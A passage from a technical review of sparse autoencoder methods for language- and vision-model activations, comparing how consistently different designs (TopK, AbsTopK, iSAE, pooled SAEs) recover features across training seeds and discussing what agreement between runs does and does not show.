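A final variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the encoder's single pass with five steps:

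$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x-b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0 .$$

The learned matrix $S$ lets the encoder revise its choice of latents according to those it chose in the previous step.

Nelson and colleagues trained each design from several seeds, with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$. In the table, code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one, after matching the dictionaries:

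| Activations | Design | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
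| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

A code overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same in both runs. AbsTopK is a small change, but it raises this to about 31 on Pythia. Adding the overlap penalty lowers it to about 28. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty instead improves agreement between the codes but slightly reduces agreement between the dictionaries, so AbsTopK scores higher on PW-MCC and the iSAE scores higher on code overlap.

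The five-step encoder reconstructs best on both models but agrees least. On synthetic data whose true features were independent random directions, the same design agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 for dictionaries and 0.997 for codes, while TopK scored 0.606 and 0.113. The comparison put TopK at a disadvantage because the true activations could be negative, and 4,096 TopK latents could not represent both signs of 4,096 features. Still, iSAE-ME's scores show that its encoder can find consistent codes when the data fit its assumptions. Nelson and colleagues therefore suspect that optimization is the main remaining obstacle on real activations.

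Training iSAE-ME on 512 million Pythia activations took about five hours, compared with four for TopK, and the overlap penalty alone added almost no time. AbsTopK alone provides most of the gain in consistency on Pythia, but it increases reconstruction error by about 7%.

### Pooling features across seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the results of ordinary training runs. They collected the decoder vectors of several TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 and removed near-duplicates, keeping a vector only if its cosine similarity with every vector already kept was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each remaining feature recurred, built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

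The new SAE contained far fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. SAEs built from the least frequent features did much worse, even worse than a randomly initialized SAE given the same brief training. The pooled SAE was also competitive on SAEBench:

| Score (higher is better) | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting known concepts from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
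| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Selective effect on one concept's classifier | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that stability and reconstruction need not conflict in this setting. They add that this doesn't show a single training run could achieve both.

The main drawback is the extra training runs. Each source SAE used a billion tokens, so a pool of ten takes about as much compute as training one SAE on 10 billion. Training a single SAE for longer can't replace pooling, because its share of unstable features levels off above zero.

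Pooling keeps only features that recur, so the high recurrence of the selected features is partly guaranteed. It also shares a weakness with selecting disentangled models by agreement, which favoured the most visible factors and missed others. Explained variance is a poor check for missed features because rare features contribute little to it. Researchers could test whether pooling itself is reproducible by building two pools from separate sets of seeds and comparing the final dictionaries.

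### How agreement can rise without better identification

The easiest way to get perfect agreement is to reuse the same seed. If the data order is also the same and the computation is deterministic, every run returns the same dictionary. The PW-MCC between runs is then 1, but the repeated runs provide no new evidence about the model. The perfect agreement between runs of principal component analysis, mentioned earlier, is just as uninformative.

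A small calculation shows how a less obvious restriction could have the same effect. Suppose that each run's decoder vector for some feature is a mixture of three perpendicular directions:

$$d = \sqrt{t}\,v + \sqrt{a}\,c + \sqrt{1-t-a}\,u .$$

Here $v$ is the true direction, $c$ is an irrelevant direction that the training method imposes on every run, and $u$ is an error specific to one run. If the errors of different runs are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between two runs is $t + a$, while the cosine of each with $v$ is only $\sqrt{t}$.

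Let $t$ be 0.5. With no imposed direction, two runs have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with the truth. If the method raises $a$ to 0.3, the cosine between runs rises to 0.8, but the cosine with the truth stays at 0.71. A reader who assumed that all errors were unrelated would infer that the cosine with the truth was 0.89.

Ordering the latents could impose such a direction by convention. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together, and their strengths are positive, independent and identically distributed. The best single direction for reconstructing both is the diagonal halfway between them. An ordered SAE whose first latent must reconstruct as well as possible on its own would learn this diagonal in every run, and the latent would represent neither feature.

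A method resolves an ambiguity more usefully if it adds information about which solution is right. Text in which the two features occur separately would provide that information. Better optimization can also help when runs disagree because they reach poor local optima. A penalty or constraint may help too, but only if the model's features have the property it favours.

The methods above are therefore hard to sort into two fixed groups:

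- AbsTopK removes a real redundancy when two opposite latents represent two ends of one feature. If two unrelated concepts merely happen to point in opposite directions, it encourages the SAE to merge them.
- The iSAE's overlap penalty makes it easier to choose between latents once the dictionary is known. But if the model represents related concepts by similar directions, the same penalty could push the learned vectors away from them.
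- Archetypal constraints and weight penalties prefer dictionaries that lie close to the data or use few latents. Neither property is evidence that the model uses those features.
- Pooling filters out features that depend on one run, but it keeps any mistake that every run makes.
- Mutual feature regularization rewards agreement during training, so agreement between the SAEs trained together can no longer serve as an independent test of their features.

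A similar problem arises when researchers retrain an SAE in several rounds. Jedryszek and Crook describe work by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), who carry the encoder directions of the most influential latents from each round into the next and freeze them. Of about 65,000 features, 197 persisted across the rounds. These features may well be important, but their persistence is weaker evidence than independent recovery would be, because their encoder directions were carried over rather than learned again.

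### Evidence beyond agreement

Researchers can test a new training method on synthetic data by checking whether GT-MCC rises along with PW-MCC. If only PW-MCC rises, the method has made the runs more alike without making them more accurate. The data need to include correlated features, rare features and features that violate the method's assumptions, since a method will look better than it should on data built to fit its assumptions.

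On real architectures, a useful control would be to run the same method on a network with random weights. Ordinary SAEs, as described earlier, agreed much less on a randomly initialized GPT-2 than on the trained one, whereas principal component analysis would give the same components on every run for both. If a new method raises agreement just as much on the random network, a likely explanation is that the method imposes a convention, although it may instead be better at finding features of individual tokens, which random networks also preserve.

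Another check is to compare different types of SAE. If only ordered SAEs find a direction, it may come from the ordering. A direction that ReLU and archetypal SAEs also find is harder to attribute to any single constraint. But all SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so even this agreement could reflect a shared mistake.

Causal interventions on the language model would provide the most informative evidence. So far, greater consistency has not clearly led to better results on SAEBench's two intervention tests, which measure selectivity and the removal of misleading cues. The pooled SAE scored slightly lower than TopK on both. The iSAE matched TopK on selectivity, at 0.043, but scored lower on cue removal, at 0.348 against 0.381. These results are weak evidence against the methods, since Chanin's audit found that a cue-removal test could rank SAEs incorrectly. The tests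 also measure effects on separate classifiers that read the activations, not on what the language model writes.

Jedryszek and Crook added individual decoder vectors to Pythia-70M's activations while it generated text, then asked GPT-5.1 whether the output had moved towards the concept in the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it.

But this comparison covers only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If we count the rest as failures, the rate with the penalty falls from 13.0% to 8.0%, and the difference from the 6.3% rate without it could be due to chance. The penalty may have made the describable latents better for steering, but the experiment doesn't show that a typical surviving latent is much better.

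A stronger test would use concepts that can vary separately, such as the language of a text and its legal style. Researchers would train an ordinary SAE and a more consistent one, choose each SAE's latents for each concept on one set of prompts, and edit the model along those latents on another set. They would adjust the edits until both SAEs changed the intended property by the same amount, then measure the unwanted changes. Random directions would provide a baseline, because a large enough edit in almost any direction affects the output. If the more consistent SAE changed the language without changing the style, and the ordinary one changed both, its higher agreement would have come with a better separation of variables the model uses. If both SAEs had the same side effects, the higher PW-MCC would not be evidence of better separation.
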